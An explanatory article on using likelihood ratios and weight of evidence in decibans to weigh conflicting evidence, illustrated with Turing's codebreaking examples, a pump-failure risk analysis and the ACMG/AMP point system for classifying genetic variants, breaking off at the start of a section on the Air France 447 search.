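# Likelihood ratios for weighing conflicting evidence in risk and safety analysis

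## Odds, likelihood ratios and where two analysts differ

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose an alarm sounds on 80% of the components that are about to fail and on 10% of those that are not. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of imminent failure. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the second, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

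Weighing evidence with likelihood ratios is part of Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. British codebreakers used the method daily in the Second World War, and doctors, forensic scientists and engineers have since adopted it. It suits risk and safety analysis because the evidence often conflicts. For example, a machine passes its inspection, but a similar machine breaks down and a sensor raises an alarm that may be spurious. Two competent analysts can read the same file and arrive at very different probabilities of an accident. If each lists a likelihood ratio for every item of evidence, readers can see which items the analysts interpreted differently, which the final probabilities alone don't show.

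### Odds and the rule for revising them

Likelihood ratios act on odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so 20% against 80% makes odds of 1 to 4. When the two hypotheses cover every possibility, a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o). Prior odds are the odds before the evidence under discussion, and posterior odds are the odds after it. One multiplication connects them:

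posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. In the more familiar form, the posterior probability of a hypothesis H is P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E), where E is the evidence. The same formula applies to the rival hypothesis, with the same P(E). Dividing one posterior by the other cancels P(E), so analysts don't have to estimate the overall probability of the evidence.

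Turing (2015) called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper written during the Second World War and typeset in 2015. In his example, which uses invented figures, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four men who die of other causes. Of 60 deaths, 12 are from heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 are from other causes, 12 of them in bed. If a man died in bed, the odds that he died of heart failure are therefore 8 to 12, or 2 to 3. The rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1/4 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of (2/3) ÷ (1/4) = 8/3 equal 2/3.

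### Weight of evidence

Combining many items of evidence means multiplying many likelihood ratios, and Turing mentions products of thousands of factors. Logarithms turn these products into sums. Turing measured the weight of evidence in bans, where one ban multiplies the odds by ten, and in practice used the deciban, a tenth of a ban. A likelihood ratio of L corresponds to 10 × log₁₀ L decibans.

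In the heart-failure example, the death in bed is worth 4.3 decibans. Turing then adds that the man's father died of heart failure (a ratio of 2/5 to 1/6, or 3.8 decibans) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 to 1/20, or 10 decibans). The evidence totals 18.1 decibans. Prior odds of 1 to 4 are minus 6 decibans, so the final odds are 12.1 decibans, or about 16 to 1.

The name came from the town of Banbury, where a printer produced the codebreakers' score sheets. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, the procedure identified one of the rotating wheels inside the German navy's Enigma cipher machine and was the basic attack on that traffic for more than two years. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, spent much of his long career afterwards explaining the idea. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm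 of the likelihood ratio, which is added to the initial log-odds to give the final log-odds.

Three decibans roughly double the odds, ten multiply them by ten, and twenty by a hundred. The scale also makes evidence for and against easy to compare. Lazic (2024), in *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference*, gives the example of ratios of 15 and 0.07, whose strengths are about equal in opposite directions, though this is hard to see until they are written on the logarithmic scale as +11.8 and −11.8. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, describes the result as a sort of ledger, with supporting weights added to the prior and contrary weights subtracted.

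Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, judged a deciban or half-deciban to be about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can detect. A deciban is a factor of roughly 5/4. If he is right, two analysts who assign ratios of 4 and 5 to the same item differ by too little to justify a long discussion. Forensic laboratories also attach verbal labels to ranges of ratios, but only the numbers are used in the calculation.

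### Two analysts and one component

Engineers A and B have to judge whether a pump component will fail before the next overhaul. Both start with odds of failure of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, based on the record of similar parts. They then learn that a monitoring alarm has sounded on the component, a test of it has found no fault, and the same part in a neighbouring pump has failed.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B | A ÷ B | Gap in decibans |
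|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Alarm | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Clean test | 1/2 | 1/10 | 5 | 7 |
| Failed sister unit | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior odds | 4 to 3 | 2 to 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of failure | 57% | 12% | | |

A's ratios multiply to 12 and B's to 1.2. A now thinks failure is more likely than not, while B thinks it only slightly more likely than at the start. Their odds differ by a factor of 10, with a factor of 5 coming from the clean test and a factor of 2 from the alarm. They agree on the prior and the sister unit's ratio. They also agree on whether each item raises or lowers the odds of failure, so if they described the evidence only in words, both would call the alarm worrying and the clean test reassuring, and the source of their disagreement would not be clear.

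In percentage points, the share of the difference due to the test depends on which ratio A changes first. If A adopts B's ratio for the test first, A's probability falls from 57% to 21%, a drop of 36 points. If A adopts B's ratio for the alarm first, the probability falls from 57% to 40%, and switching the test afterwards lowers it to 12%, a further drop of 28 points. In either order, switching the test changes the odds by a factor of 5.

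Each ratio compares two probabilities, and the engineers can work out what to investigate by looking at where those probabilities differ. Suppose both accept that a sound component always passes the test. A's ratio of 1/2 then means that the test detects 50% of the components that will fail, and B's ratio of 1/10 means that it detects 90%. Someone can check this by running the test on parts already known to be bad and counting how many it detects. For the alarm, suppose both accept that it sounds on 80% of failing components. A then puts the false-alarm rate at 10% and B at 20%, a difference that the engineers may be able to settle from the maintenance log. The test is the main crux between them, where a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the main hypothesis. It is the better place to spend money, because a finding in B's favour on the test would lower A's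 estimate to 21%, while one on the alarm would lower it only to 40%.

The same table can also show where two analysts who reach the same probability disagree about the evidence. A third engineer who assigned ratios of 4 to the alarm, 1 to the clean test and 3 to the sister unit would reach 57%, as A did. The ratio of 1 means that this engineer, unlike A, thinks the clean test provides no evidence either way.

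Turing found that if a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour averages exactly 1 over all the results that might have occurred, which gives analysts a way to check their ratios. Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six has a ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and any other face has a ratio of 4/5. With a fair die the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. So an engineer who gives the alarm a ratio of 8 must also give silence a ratio below 1. On A's figures, the ratio for silence is 20% to 90%, or about 0.22. An analyst who treats an alarm as evidence for the hypothesis but silence as no evidence either way must have at least one ratio wrong, and the same reasoning applies to searches that find nothing.

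### Hypotheses definite enough to give probabilities

The calculation is only as good as the hypotheses that go into it. "The component is in poor condition" is too vague to give a probability that the alarm will sound. "The component will crack through within 500 hours at its rated load" comes much closer, because an engineer can picture such a component and consider what the sensor would register. The rival hypothesis needs to be equally specific.

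*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, treats understanding the hypotheses as the main precondition for updating on evidence. In its murder example, until the detective has some idea of how anyone could have carried out the killing, the detective can't estimate how probable any piece of evidence would be if a given suspect were guilty. This difficulty is easy to miss in textbook exercises, because everyone knows what to expect from a biased coin or a sick patient. But most people would have to work out what the world would look like if a stranger's theory of a new technology were true.

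A likelihood ratio can also be correct but apply to a hypothesis other than the one at issue. Lazic gives the example of a fingerprint at a crime scene that has a one-in-a-million chance of matching someone who didn't leave it. If the suspect's print matches, the ratio is a million in favour of the hypothesis that the suspect left it. But if the crime took place in the suspect's own home, the print would be there whether or not the suspect was guilty, so the ratio for guilt is about 1.

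An analyst doesn't always have to write down both probabilities. Good points out that in legal cases the probability of the exact evidence is usually minute under either hypothesis, often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it must be easier to judge the ratio directly. But the analyst still needs two definite situations to compare.

### Dependent evidence and the chain rule

An analyst can multiply the separate ratios of several items only if the items are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In Turing's example of the dead man, a ground-floor bedroom must not make death in bed any more or less likely among men who died of heart failure, or among men who died of something else. Two good tests of one component will usually agree because both respond to its condition, and agreement of this kind doesn't prevent the analyst from multiplying their ratios. Multiplying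 is wrong if the result of one test still changes the probability of the other's result once the component's condition is known.

For such cases there is a chain rule. The ratio for two items together is

[P(E₁ given H) ÷ P(E₁ given rival)] × [P(E₂ given H and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ given rival and E₁)]

Each likelihood ratio after the first is conditional on all the evidence already counted, so the ratio for a third item would be conditional on the first two. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require the items to be independent.

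Repeated reports are the clearest case. An operator hears the pump alarm and notes it in the log. A supervisor reads the log and emails the head of maintenance, who mentions the alarm in the weekly summary. If A gives each of these three documents a ratio of 8, the product is 512, and odds of 1 to 9 become 512 to 9, a probability of 98%. But once the log entry exists, the email and the weekly summary are just as likely whether or not the component is failing, so each has a conditional ratio of 1. The correct product is 8, which gives odds of 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

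Henrion gives an example from the weeks after the Chernobyl accident. A listener hears on the radio that several thousand people may already be dead and gives the report little credence. Other stations and the newspapers carry similar reports, and the listener's belief grows. Then the listener learns that every report came from one wire-service story, based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview with Moscow. Most people can see that their belief should drop again. The well-known expert systems of the time could not make that correction because they had fixed assumptions about dependence built in. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) traces the fault in one family of these systems to attaching a single number to each rule, whatever other evidence the system already had. Such systems overcount evidence from positively correlated sources and undercount evidence from negatively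 correlated ones.

Partial dependence is more common than outright repetition and harder to spot. Suppose the pump test misses half of all failing components because it cannot reach one side of a weld. A second clean result from the same test then adds almost nothing, since the test will miss a crack on the hidden side both times. A different kind of test would add more. The LessWrong essay makes the same point about rapid tests for COVID-19, and warns that people also double-count evidence without doing any calculation. They remember a series of small impressions that all pointed the same way and feel that these add up to a great deal, when each was the same impression repeated. The essay suggests that if the product of the ratios is enormous but no single item seemed remarkable when it arrived, the numbers are probably wrong.

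Dependence between items of evidence can also give weight to an item that has none on its own. In an example that Heckerman discusses, Mr. Holmes learns from his neighbours that his burglar alarm is ringing. He remembers that earthquakes can set it off, and then hears on the radio that there has been one. Without the alarm, news of an earthquake would have no bearing on whether there was a burglary, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. Once the alarm has rung, the ratio is well below 1 because the earthquake explains the ringing.

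The chain rule gives the same total for any order of the items, but each item's share depends on the order. If Holmes hears the news first, the news does not change the odds and the alarm raises them only a little. If he learns of the alarm first, it raises the odds a lot and the news then reverses much of that increase. Two analysts who want to break down a disagreement over dependent items must therefore agree on an order before they compare ratios item by item.

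Analysts cannot apply the chain rule when they don't know how the items of evidence depend on one another, because they lack the conditional probabilities it requires. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, compare measures of evidence on 21 criteria, one of which is whether evidence from several sources can be combined without strong assumptions about dependence. Likelihood ratios don't meet this criterion, but the measure they propose, the e-value, does. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 under every version of the hypothesis it counts against, a generalisation of the property that Turing noticed. They note, however, that a small e-value need not be evidence in favour of that hypothesis, so the e-value is not a direct substitute for the likelihood ratio in a two-sided comparison. The other option is to approximate. Turing treated successive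 letters of a cipher as independent because it was useful, though he said this was not quite correct.

### Ratios for readers with different priors

Prior odds are often the most contested number in an argument. Good gives the example of an accused person whose initial probability of guilt is tiny if the starting population is everybody in the world, and much larger if it is the inhabitants of the town where the crime took place. An expert who reports only a posterior probability has already chosen the prior odds for readers, who could apply their own if given the likelihood ratio instead.

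In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, Halpern and Pucella (2014) define evidence as a function that takes prior beliefs and returns posterior ones. In their example, a coin that is either fair or double-headed lands heads 20 times in a row. The likelihood ratio in favour of the double-headed coin is 2²⁰, a little over a million. Somebody who thought the two coins equally likely should now be almost certain that the coin is double-headed. But if they knew it came from a barrel holding a billion fair coins and one double-headed one, they should still think it fair, at odds of about 950 to 1. Two people can therefore accept the same report of the tosses and reach opposite conclusions about the coin because they started with different prior odds.

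For the pump, a plant manager who has seen an unusual number of failures this year may prefer prior odds of 1 to 4. The manager can multiply these by A's combined ratio of 12 to get 3 to 1, or by B's 1.2 to get 3 to 10, without asking either engineer to redo anything.

### When the rival covers several possibilities

That separation requires each hypothesis to fix the probability of the evidence, which most hypotheses in risk analysis do not do. "The coin is fair" fixes the probability of every run of tosses, but "the component will not fail" is a composite hypothesis, covering several possibilities that give the evidence different probabilities.

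Suppose that some sound components have a healthy sensor, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and others have a degraded sensor, which gives one 55% of the time. The probability of an alarm given "will not fail" then depends on how common degraded sensors are among sound components. A thinks one in ten are degraded, so the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. B thinks three in ten are, so the rate is 20%. These rates give A a likelihood ratio of 8 and B a ratio of 4. A and B agree on the false-alarm rate for each type of sensor, but they disagree on the prior probability that a sound component's sensor is degraded. Leaving the prior odds of failure out of the report doesn't remove this disagreement, because the likelihood ratio itself depends on how common degraded sensors are.

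Statisticians call a likelihood ratio that involves this kind of averaging a Bayes factor. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* states the general result that the factor for a composite hypothesis is the average of its members' factors, each weighted by the member's probability within the composite. Here the rival hypothesis is the composite one, so the averaging is in the denominator. Zabell explains that the codebreakers needed the theorem because they might know from experience that two-thirds of messages were of one type and one-third of another, without knowing the type of a particular message.

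Chugg and colleagues observe that plain likelihood ratios are not immediately well defined for composite hypotheses, and the available extensions differ. One of them, the generalised likelihood ratio, uses the best-fitting member on each side instead of an average. The degraded sensor fits the alarm better than the healthy one, so the ratio falls to 80% over 55%, or about 1.5. Against the healthy sensor alone, it would be 16. One alarm can therefore give a ratio of 1.5, 4, 8 or 16 even when analysts agree on every measured rate. The statistician Herman Rubin objected to Good that the probability of the evidence given a composite hypothesis is not well defined. Good accepted this for non-Bayesian statistics but replied that a Bayesian assumes a definite value. His reply is consistent, but the value then depends on somebody's judgement about the mixture.

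Pieces of evidence can also be dependent under a composite rival hypothesis, even if they are independent under each of the hypotheses it combines. Assume that, for any given component and sensor, two soundings of the alarm are independent. If the component is sound, the first alarm raises the probability that its sensor is degraded from 10% to 55%, so a second false alarm has a probability of 32.5%. The likelihood ratio for the second alarm is therefore about 2.5, whereas A might expect 8 again. Heckerman makes the general point with an unidentified aircraft. Airspeed, fuselage size and heat plume may be independent clues for each type of aircraft, but they cannot be independent given "not that type", which combines all the other types.

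The hardest part of a composite rival to account for is an explanation that nobody has thought of. Turing considered three intercepted messages that all had the letters V and G in the 17th and 18th places. He guessed a prior of 1 in 5,000,000 that a rule put them there. There are 676 possible pairs of letters, so the likelihood ratio against pure chance is 676³, about 309 million, and the posterior odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. Turing called this argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only two possibilities. The cipher might permit four pairs in those places, and VG might have come up three times by luck. If the four pairs are equally likely, the ratio against that rival is 64. Turing listed further alternatives and advised keeping in mind theories that nobody had yet suggested.

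Combining a likelihood ratio with prior odds from a different comparison can mislead more than either number alone. *How to Inflate your Bayes Factor with Nothing*, a blog post replying to an argument by Lydia McGrew about historical evidence, works through a case with three possibilities. H has a prior probability of 1% and predicts the evidence with certainty. M, a rival built to explain the same evidence, has a prior of 5% and predicts it with probability 0.5. N, in which nothing of interest happened, has a prior of 94% and predicts it with probability 0. McGrew holds that one must compare H with its whole negation, M and N together, which gives a ratio of almost 40. Comparing H with M alone gives a ratio of 2. Both calculations give posterior odds of 1 to 2.5 for H, because the larger ratio is multiplied by prior odds of 1 to 99 and the smaller by prior odds of 1 to 5.

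The post treats the larger figure as an artificial boost. The ratio is correct for the question McGrew asks, but it is easy to misuse. A reader who applied the 40 to the 1-to-5 odds between H and M would put the probability of H at almost 90%, when the right answer is 29%. Anyone who publishes a ratio against "not H" has to state what "not H" contains and in what proportions, or readers cannot tell which prior odds to use.

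The post recommends listing every hypothesis with its prior and its likelihood, and combining them only at the end. Halpern and Pucella take a similar approach with a measure that divides each hypothesis's likelihood by the sum of all the likelihoods and needs no prior. For the pump, the engineers would report three probabilities of an alarm: 80% for a failing component, 5% for a sound component with a healthy sensor, and 55% for a sound component with a degraded sensor. They would leave the reader to combine them. Alternatively, they could check how many of the plant's sensors are degraded.

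## Genetic variants: turning graded evidence into numbers

Clinical geneticists routinely weigh conflicting evidence, and since 2015 many have moved from grading it in words to adding it up in points. A laboratory that sequences a patient's genes finds many differences from the reference sequence, called variants, and has to decide whether any of them causes disease. A variant may be absent from databases of the general population, which suggests harm, while a computer program predicts that it leaves the protein intact. Doctors may start treatment or surveillance because of a "pathogenic" (disease-causing) result, and may stop surveillance for relatives who don't carry the variant.

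### Grades and combining rules

Most laboratories follow *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), a guideline that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) produced jointly with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). It covers single-gene diseases and has five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain, a figure the guideline describes as arbitrary.

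Curators, the specialists who classify variants, check each one against a list of 28 criteria. Each criterion has a grade, which is supporting, moderate, strong or very strong for evidence that a variant is pathogenic, and supporting, strong or "stand-alone" for evidence that it is benign. Rules for combining the grades then determine the variant's class. A variant is likely pathogenic if it has one strong and one moderate item, or three moderate items, and pathogenic if it has two strong items. When the evidence conflicts, the variant defaults to uncertain significance, but the guideline doesn't define how strong the opposing evidence has to be.

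The workgroup also considered a point system, with positive points for pathogenic evidence and negative points for benign evidence. Most of the people it consulted preferred this system, but the workgroup rejected it because points would imply a quantitative understanding of each criterion that the science did not yet support.

### From grades to likelihood ratios

Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018) asked in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* whether likelihood ratios could reproduce the rules. They call these likelihood ratios "odds of pathogenicity", although the ratios are not odds.

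Tavtigian and colleagues noticed that the rules repeatedly allow two items of one grade to replace one item of the next grade up. If the ratios multiply, the ratio for each grade must be the square of the ratio for the grade below. That leaves only two numbers to choose, the ratio for very strong evidence and the prior probability. They illustrate the system with a ratio of 350 and a prior of 10%. Taking repeated square roots of 350 gives the other ratios in the table, which also shows the points they added later.

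| Grade | Example of evidence that a variant is pathogenic | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | It should abolish the gene's product, and loss of that product causes the disease | 350 | 8 |
| Strong | It is new in an affected child, and tests confirm who the parents are | 18.7 | 4 |
| Moderate | It is absent from population databases | 4.3 | 2 |
| Supporting | Computer programs predict damage | 2.08 | 1 |

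Benign evidence has the reciprocal ratios, so a supporting benign item has a ratio of 1/2.08, or 0.48. The model leaves out the stand-alone criterion, which classifies any variant as benign if its population frequency exceeds 5%. That criterion overrides all other evidence, which no finite ratio can do.

Suppose a variant is new in an affected child, with parentage confirmed, and is absent from population databases. The first finding has a likelihood ratio of 18.7 and the second 4.3, which multiply to about 81. A prior probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are about 9 to 1, or 90%, and the variant is classified as likely pathogenic. If computer programs then predict that the variant has no effect, which counts as supporting benign evidence, the odds fall to about 4.3 to 1, or 81%, and the classification changes to uncertain.

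Tavtigian and colleagues chose these ratios to make the committee's rules fit two thresholds, rather than estimating them by counting variants. The 90% threshold was the committee's own, and the 99% threshold for "pathogenic" came from earlier work on cancer genes. The committee had not considered Bayes' theorem when it wrote the rules, so the good fit suggests that its experts were grading evidence fairly consistently. It does not show that a "strong" finding is 18.7 times as probable for a pathogenic variant as for a benign one.

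Two of the 18 combinations do not fit the model, whatever values it uses. Two strong items count as pathogenic under the guideline, but their ratios multiply to 350, which gives a probability of 97.5%, below the required 99%. One very strong and one moderate item count only as likely pathogenic, yet they give 99.4%. Tavtigian and colleagues worry more about the first mismatch, since overstating the evidence that a variant is pathogenic is more likely to cause a serious clinical error. *Re‐evaluation of missense variant classifications in NF2* reports that British guidelines corrected both in 2020. Two strong items now need further support to reach "pathogenic", and one very strong item with one moderate item is enough.

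The model can also combine contradictory evidence. A variant with one very strong and two moderate items of pathogenic evidence still has a 99.7% probability of being pathogenic after a supporting benign item, so it remains pathogenic. A variant with two strong pathogenic items and one strong benign item has a probability of 67.5%, so it is classified as uncertain. Under the 2015 wording, a cautious laboratory could have called both variants uncertain.

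### Points as logarithms

*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker, 2020) replaced multiplying likelihood ratios with adding points. Each grade's ratio is the square of the one below, so its logarithm is double, which gives the 1, 2, 4 and 8 points in the table. Benign evidence has negative points. The number of points is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to base 2.08, so a point is a unit of weight of evidence, equal to about 3.2 of Turing's decibans.

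The child's variant has 4 + 2 = 6 points, and the benign prediction reduces this to 5. On the same scale, the prior odds of 1 to 9 are −3 points, so 6 points of evidence give a net +3, or odds of 9 to 1. This is why "likely pathogenic" begins at 6. "Pathogenic" begins at 10 because 9 points give 98.8% and 10 give 99.4%. Totals from 0 to 5 are classed as "uncertain", and totals below 0 as "likely benign" or "benign".

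*Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* reports a variant with conflicting evidence. It was too common in the population for the disease (strong benign, −4), but computer programs predicted damage (moderate, +2). The total of −2 makes the variant likely benign, with about a 2.5% probability of being pathogenic.

Switching to points changes relatively few classifications. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied points to 6,606 variants that experts had already classified, and 299 (4.5%) moved to another class. Some of these changes matter to patients, including 43 variants that went from pathogenic to uncertain.

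### Nine laboratories and 99 variants

The points system specifies how to combine graded evidence, but a curator still has to choose the grades. *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues, 2016) tested how well laboratories agree. All nine laboratories classified nine variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. Each laboratory used both its own methods and the 2015 guideline.

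The laboratories agreed fully on 34% of the variants, and the guideline produced no more agreement than their own methods. The set contained more than the usual share of difficult variants, so agreement in everyday work was probably higher. After emails and conference calls, the laboratories agreed on 70 of the 99 variants, or 71%.

The clarifications from these discussions show how differently curators could read the same criterion. One is that long insertions and deletions may be absent from population databases only because sequencing can miss them. Another applies to the criterion that gives strong weight to a variant that makes the same change to the protein as a known pathogenic variant. The known variant must not be the one under assessment, because the conclusion would then be evidence for itself. The laboratories also suggested a lower grade for functional assays (laboratory tests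 of whether a gene or its protein still works) that have had little validation.

The points show how much one such choice can matter. Suppose two laboratories agree on one moderate item of evidence that a variant is harmful, but one grades an assay result as strong and the other as supporting. Their totals are 6 and 3 points, which correspond to probabilities of 90% and 50%. The laboratories disagree only about the assay, so they can look for evidence about how well it separates harmful variants from harmless ones.

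Laboratories can also disagree even when they would assign the same ratio to each piece of evidence. *Clinical laboratories implement the ACMG AMP guidelines to resolve differences* (Harrison, 2016) describes a pilot on 115 variants with conflicting entries in ClinVar, a public database of classifications. Sharing internal evidence, such as data on patients' families, resolved 15% of the differences. More than 40% of the differences came from out-of-date classifications. Laboratories therefore need to check that they are using the same evidence before they compare grades.

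### Measuring ratios on known variants

The way to check a grade is to run the test on variants whose status is already known. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, explain how to do this for functional assays. They wrote for ClinGen, a US consortium that develops standards for classifying variants. The 2015 guideline had allowed any "well-established" assay to count as strong evidence. Brnich and colleagues start from no evidence and let the assay earn its grade. Their formula is

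ratio = [P₂ × (1 − P₁)] ÷ [(1 − P₂) × P₁]

where P₁ is the proportion of pathogenic variants among all the known variants tested, and P₂ is the proportion among those with an abnormal result. This is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

If an assay sorts ten pathogenic and ten benign variants without a mistake, the formula gives an infinite ratio. Brnich and colleagues therefore add one misclassified variant to each group to allow for a future error. The abnormal group then has ten pathogenic variants and one benign, so P₂ is 10/11. With P₁ at 1/2, the ratio is 10, which is enough for moderate evidence but not for strong. An assay would need to sort 19 variants of each kind without a mistake to reach the 18.7 required for strong evidence.

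Many published assays have tested far fewer variants. If an assay has had no formal statistical analysis, Brnich and colleagues ask for at least 11 known variants before it can provide moderate evidence. They also warn that a normal result may deserve less weight than an abnormal one, since an assay of one function can miss damage to another.

Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, did the same for 13 computer programs that predict the effect of missense variants, which change a single amino acid in a protein. They calibrated the programs on 11,834 variants from ClinVar. For each possible score, they compared how common nearby scores were among pathogenic and benign variants. They gave a score a grade only if the cautious end of the confidence interval for its likelihood ratio reached the ratio required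 for that grade.

Comparing nearby scores matters because an average over everything above a cut-off includes extreme variants, so it would overstate the evidence that a borderline variant is harmful. CADD is a widely used program whose developers recommended 20 as the threshold for a harmful variant, but a score of 20 had a ratio of 0.16, which is moderate evidence that the variant is benign. However, four of the programs could provide strong evidence of harm at their highest scores, where the 2015 guideline had allowed only supporting evidence. When Pejaver and colleagues checked this on 9,114 newer variants, the four programs had ratios of 39 to 57 in their "strong" ranges, above the required 33.5.

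Calibration is only as reliable as the set of known variants it uses. If a program learned from a variant during training, its success on that variant is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones, so Pejaver and colleagues removed the training variants that they could identify. Laboratories may also have used a program's prediction when they classified a variant for ClinVar, in which case the program is partly being tested against its own output. Brnich and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem with functional data by accepting only variants that curators can classify without it. Pejaver and colleagues ask ClinVar to record which program and score contributed to each classification, so that later studies can exclude variants whose classification relied on the program being tested.

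The calibration set also had to leave out variants of uncertain significance, the ones for which laboratories most need help. If these variants are also harder for the programs to classify, the measured ratios will be too far from 1 for them. Ratios that hold across the genome may also be wrong for one gene, so *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* uses a predictor with thresholds calibrated for a single gene.

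### One prior for every variant

The point system has a fixed prior of 10%. Tavtigian and colleagues justify this figure with the example of a laboratory that tests a panel of relevant genes and finds about ten variants, one of which causes the disease. The figure is also close to the measured rate of pathogenicity for several types of variant in the breast-cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. With a ratio of 350 for very strong evidence, most of the rules work for priors between 10% and 32%.

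Many variants fall outside that range. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic in a general reference population. At that prior, 6 points give a probability of 79%, not 90%. The prior can be even lower for a variant that a laboratory finds while investigating something else. At a prior of 1%, 6 points give 45%, and even 10 points, enough for a "pathogenic" classification, give only 94%.

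A laboratory could solve this by choosing a prior for each variant and adding the same evidence to it. Pejaver and colleagues instead kept the combining rules and raised the ratio required for each grade, to 2.4, 5.8, 33.5 and 1,124. "Strong" therefore means a ratio of at least 33.5 for a computer program but 18.7 for a functional assay, though both earn 4 points. This scores the programs cautiously, since a ratio of 33.5 would be worth almost 5 points on the original scale, but a grade now reflects the prior as well as the evidence.

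### Evidence counted twice

Adding points assumes that the items of evidence are independent given the variant's true status. The guideline has always included some protection against double-counting. Many prediction programs use the same inputs, so curators may count their combined result only once. Richards and colleagues also warn that the same patient can appear in several publications, and that overlapping authors are the first clue.

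Scores from prediction programs often reflect whether a variant lies in a critical part of the protein, which a separate criterion already counts as moderate evidence. Better calibration has made this overlap more serious because a program can now provide strong evidence. The two items then total 6 points, enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic, even though both may largely reflect the same fact. Pejaver and colleagues recommend capping the pair at 4 points, which gives a 67.5% probability that the variant is pathogenic and leaves its classification uncertain.

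The cap is used in place of a conditional ratio that nobody has measured, so it will be too strict for some variants and too lenient for others. Defenders of the point system argue, as *OtoVCE* does for hearing-loss variants, that most of the evidence comes from distinct kinds of data and that caps limit the remaining overlap. This argument is less reassuring for functional assays. Brnich and colleagues could not agree on whether two different kinds of assay may count separately, because it is very hard to show that they measure independent functions.

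Choosing among scores can also inflate the total. If a curator runs 13 programs and reports the most alarming score, that score is weaker evidence than its calibration indicates. Pejaver and colleagues therefore tell laboratories to choose one program before seeing any results.

### The revised guideline

The guideline's planned replacement, version 4.0, is based on the point system that the 2015 workgroup rejected. ClinGen had presented a draft at a workshop by April 2025, according to Zifo's *ACMG V4 Draft Preview* (2025). Laboratories have begun adopting points before the final text is released. Slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026) describe points as already encouraged and the old code combinations as being phased out.

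The boundary between "likely benign" and "benign" is still changing. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes* applies the 2020 system with "benign" starting at −7 points, while the Mayo slides start it at −6. Laner (2026), in a talk on variant classification, starts it at −4, as does the draft. With a 10% prior, a score of −7 gives a probability of harm of about 0.07%, and −4 gives 0.6%.

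In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tested the draft on 30 variants, each classified 26 times on average. Agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the variants when the "likely" classes were merged into their neighbours, leaving only pathogenic, uncertain and benign. The 34% agreement in 2016 required every laboratory to choose the same one of five classes, so the two results are not directly comparable. By that stricter standard, the pilot's curators were unanimous on 12 variants, though unanimity is much harder to reach among 26 people than among three. The organisers had also supplied supporting evidence, including clinical data, to remove one source of disagreement. Agreement was lowest on large deletions that leave the rest of the protein readable, where the draft gave too little guidance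 on judging the damage.

The pilot also asked curators whether they agreed with the class each variant's points had produced. For four variants, more than 20% disagreed, and three of those variants had been classed as "likely benign" on a single negative point. One point is enough because the fixed prior gives a variant with no evidence a 10% probability of being pathogenic, exactly on the boundary of "likely benign", and the point lowers that to about 5%. With a prior of 20%, the same point would lower the probability only to nearly 11%, and the variant would still be classed as uncertain.

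Biesecker and colleagues expected a further pilot, open to all laboratories, to start in March 2026. In July, ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) recorded a new cap on overlapping evidence about splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins a gene's message. ClinGen labels the calculator as a tool for piloting the draft, not for clinical use.

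## Air France Flight 447: what an empty search shows

Geneticists can test a grade of evidence on thousands of known variants, but people searching for a lost airliner have only one wreck to find, so they must judge much of the evidence by experience. Air France Flight 447 is a useful case because the searchers eventually found the wreck, and anyone can now compare their ratios with its actual location.

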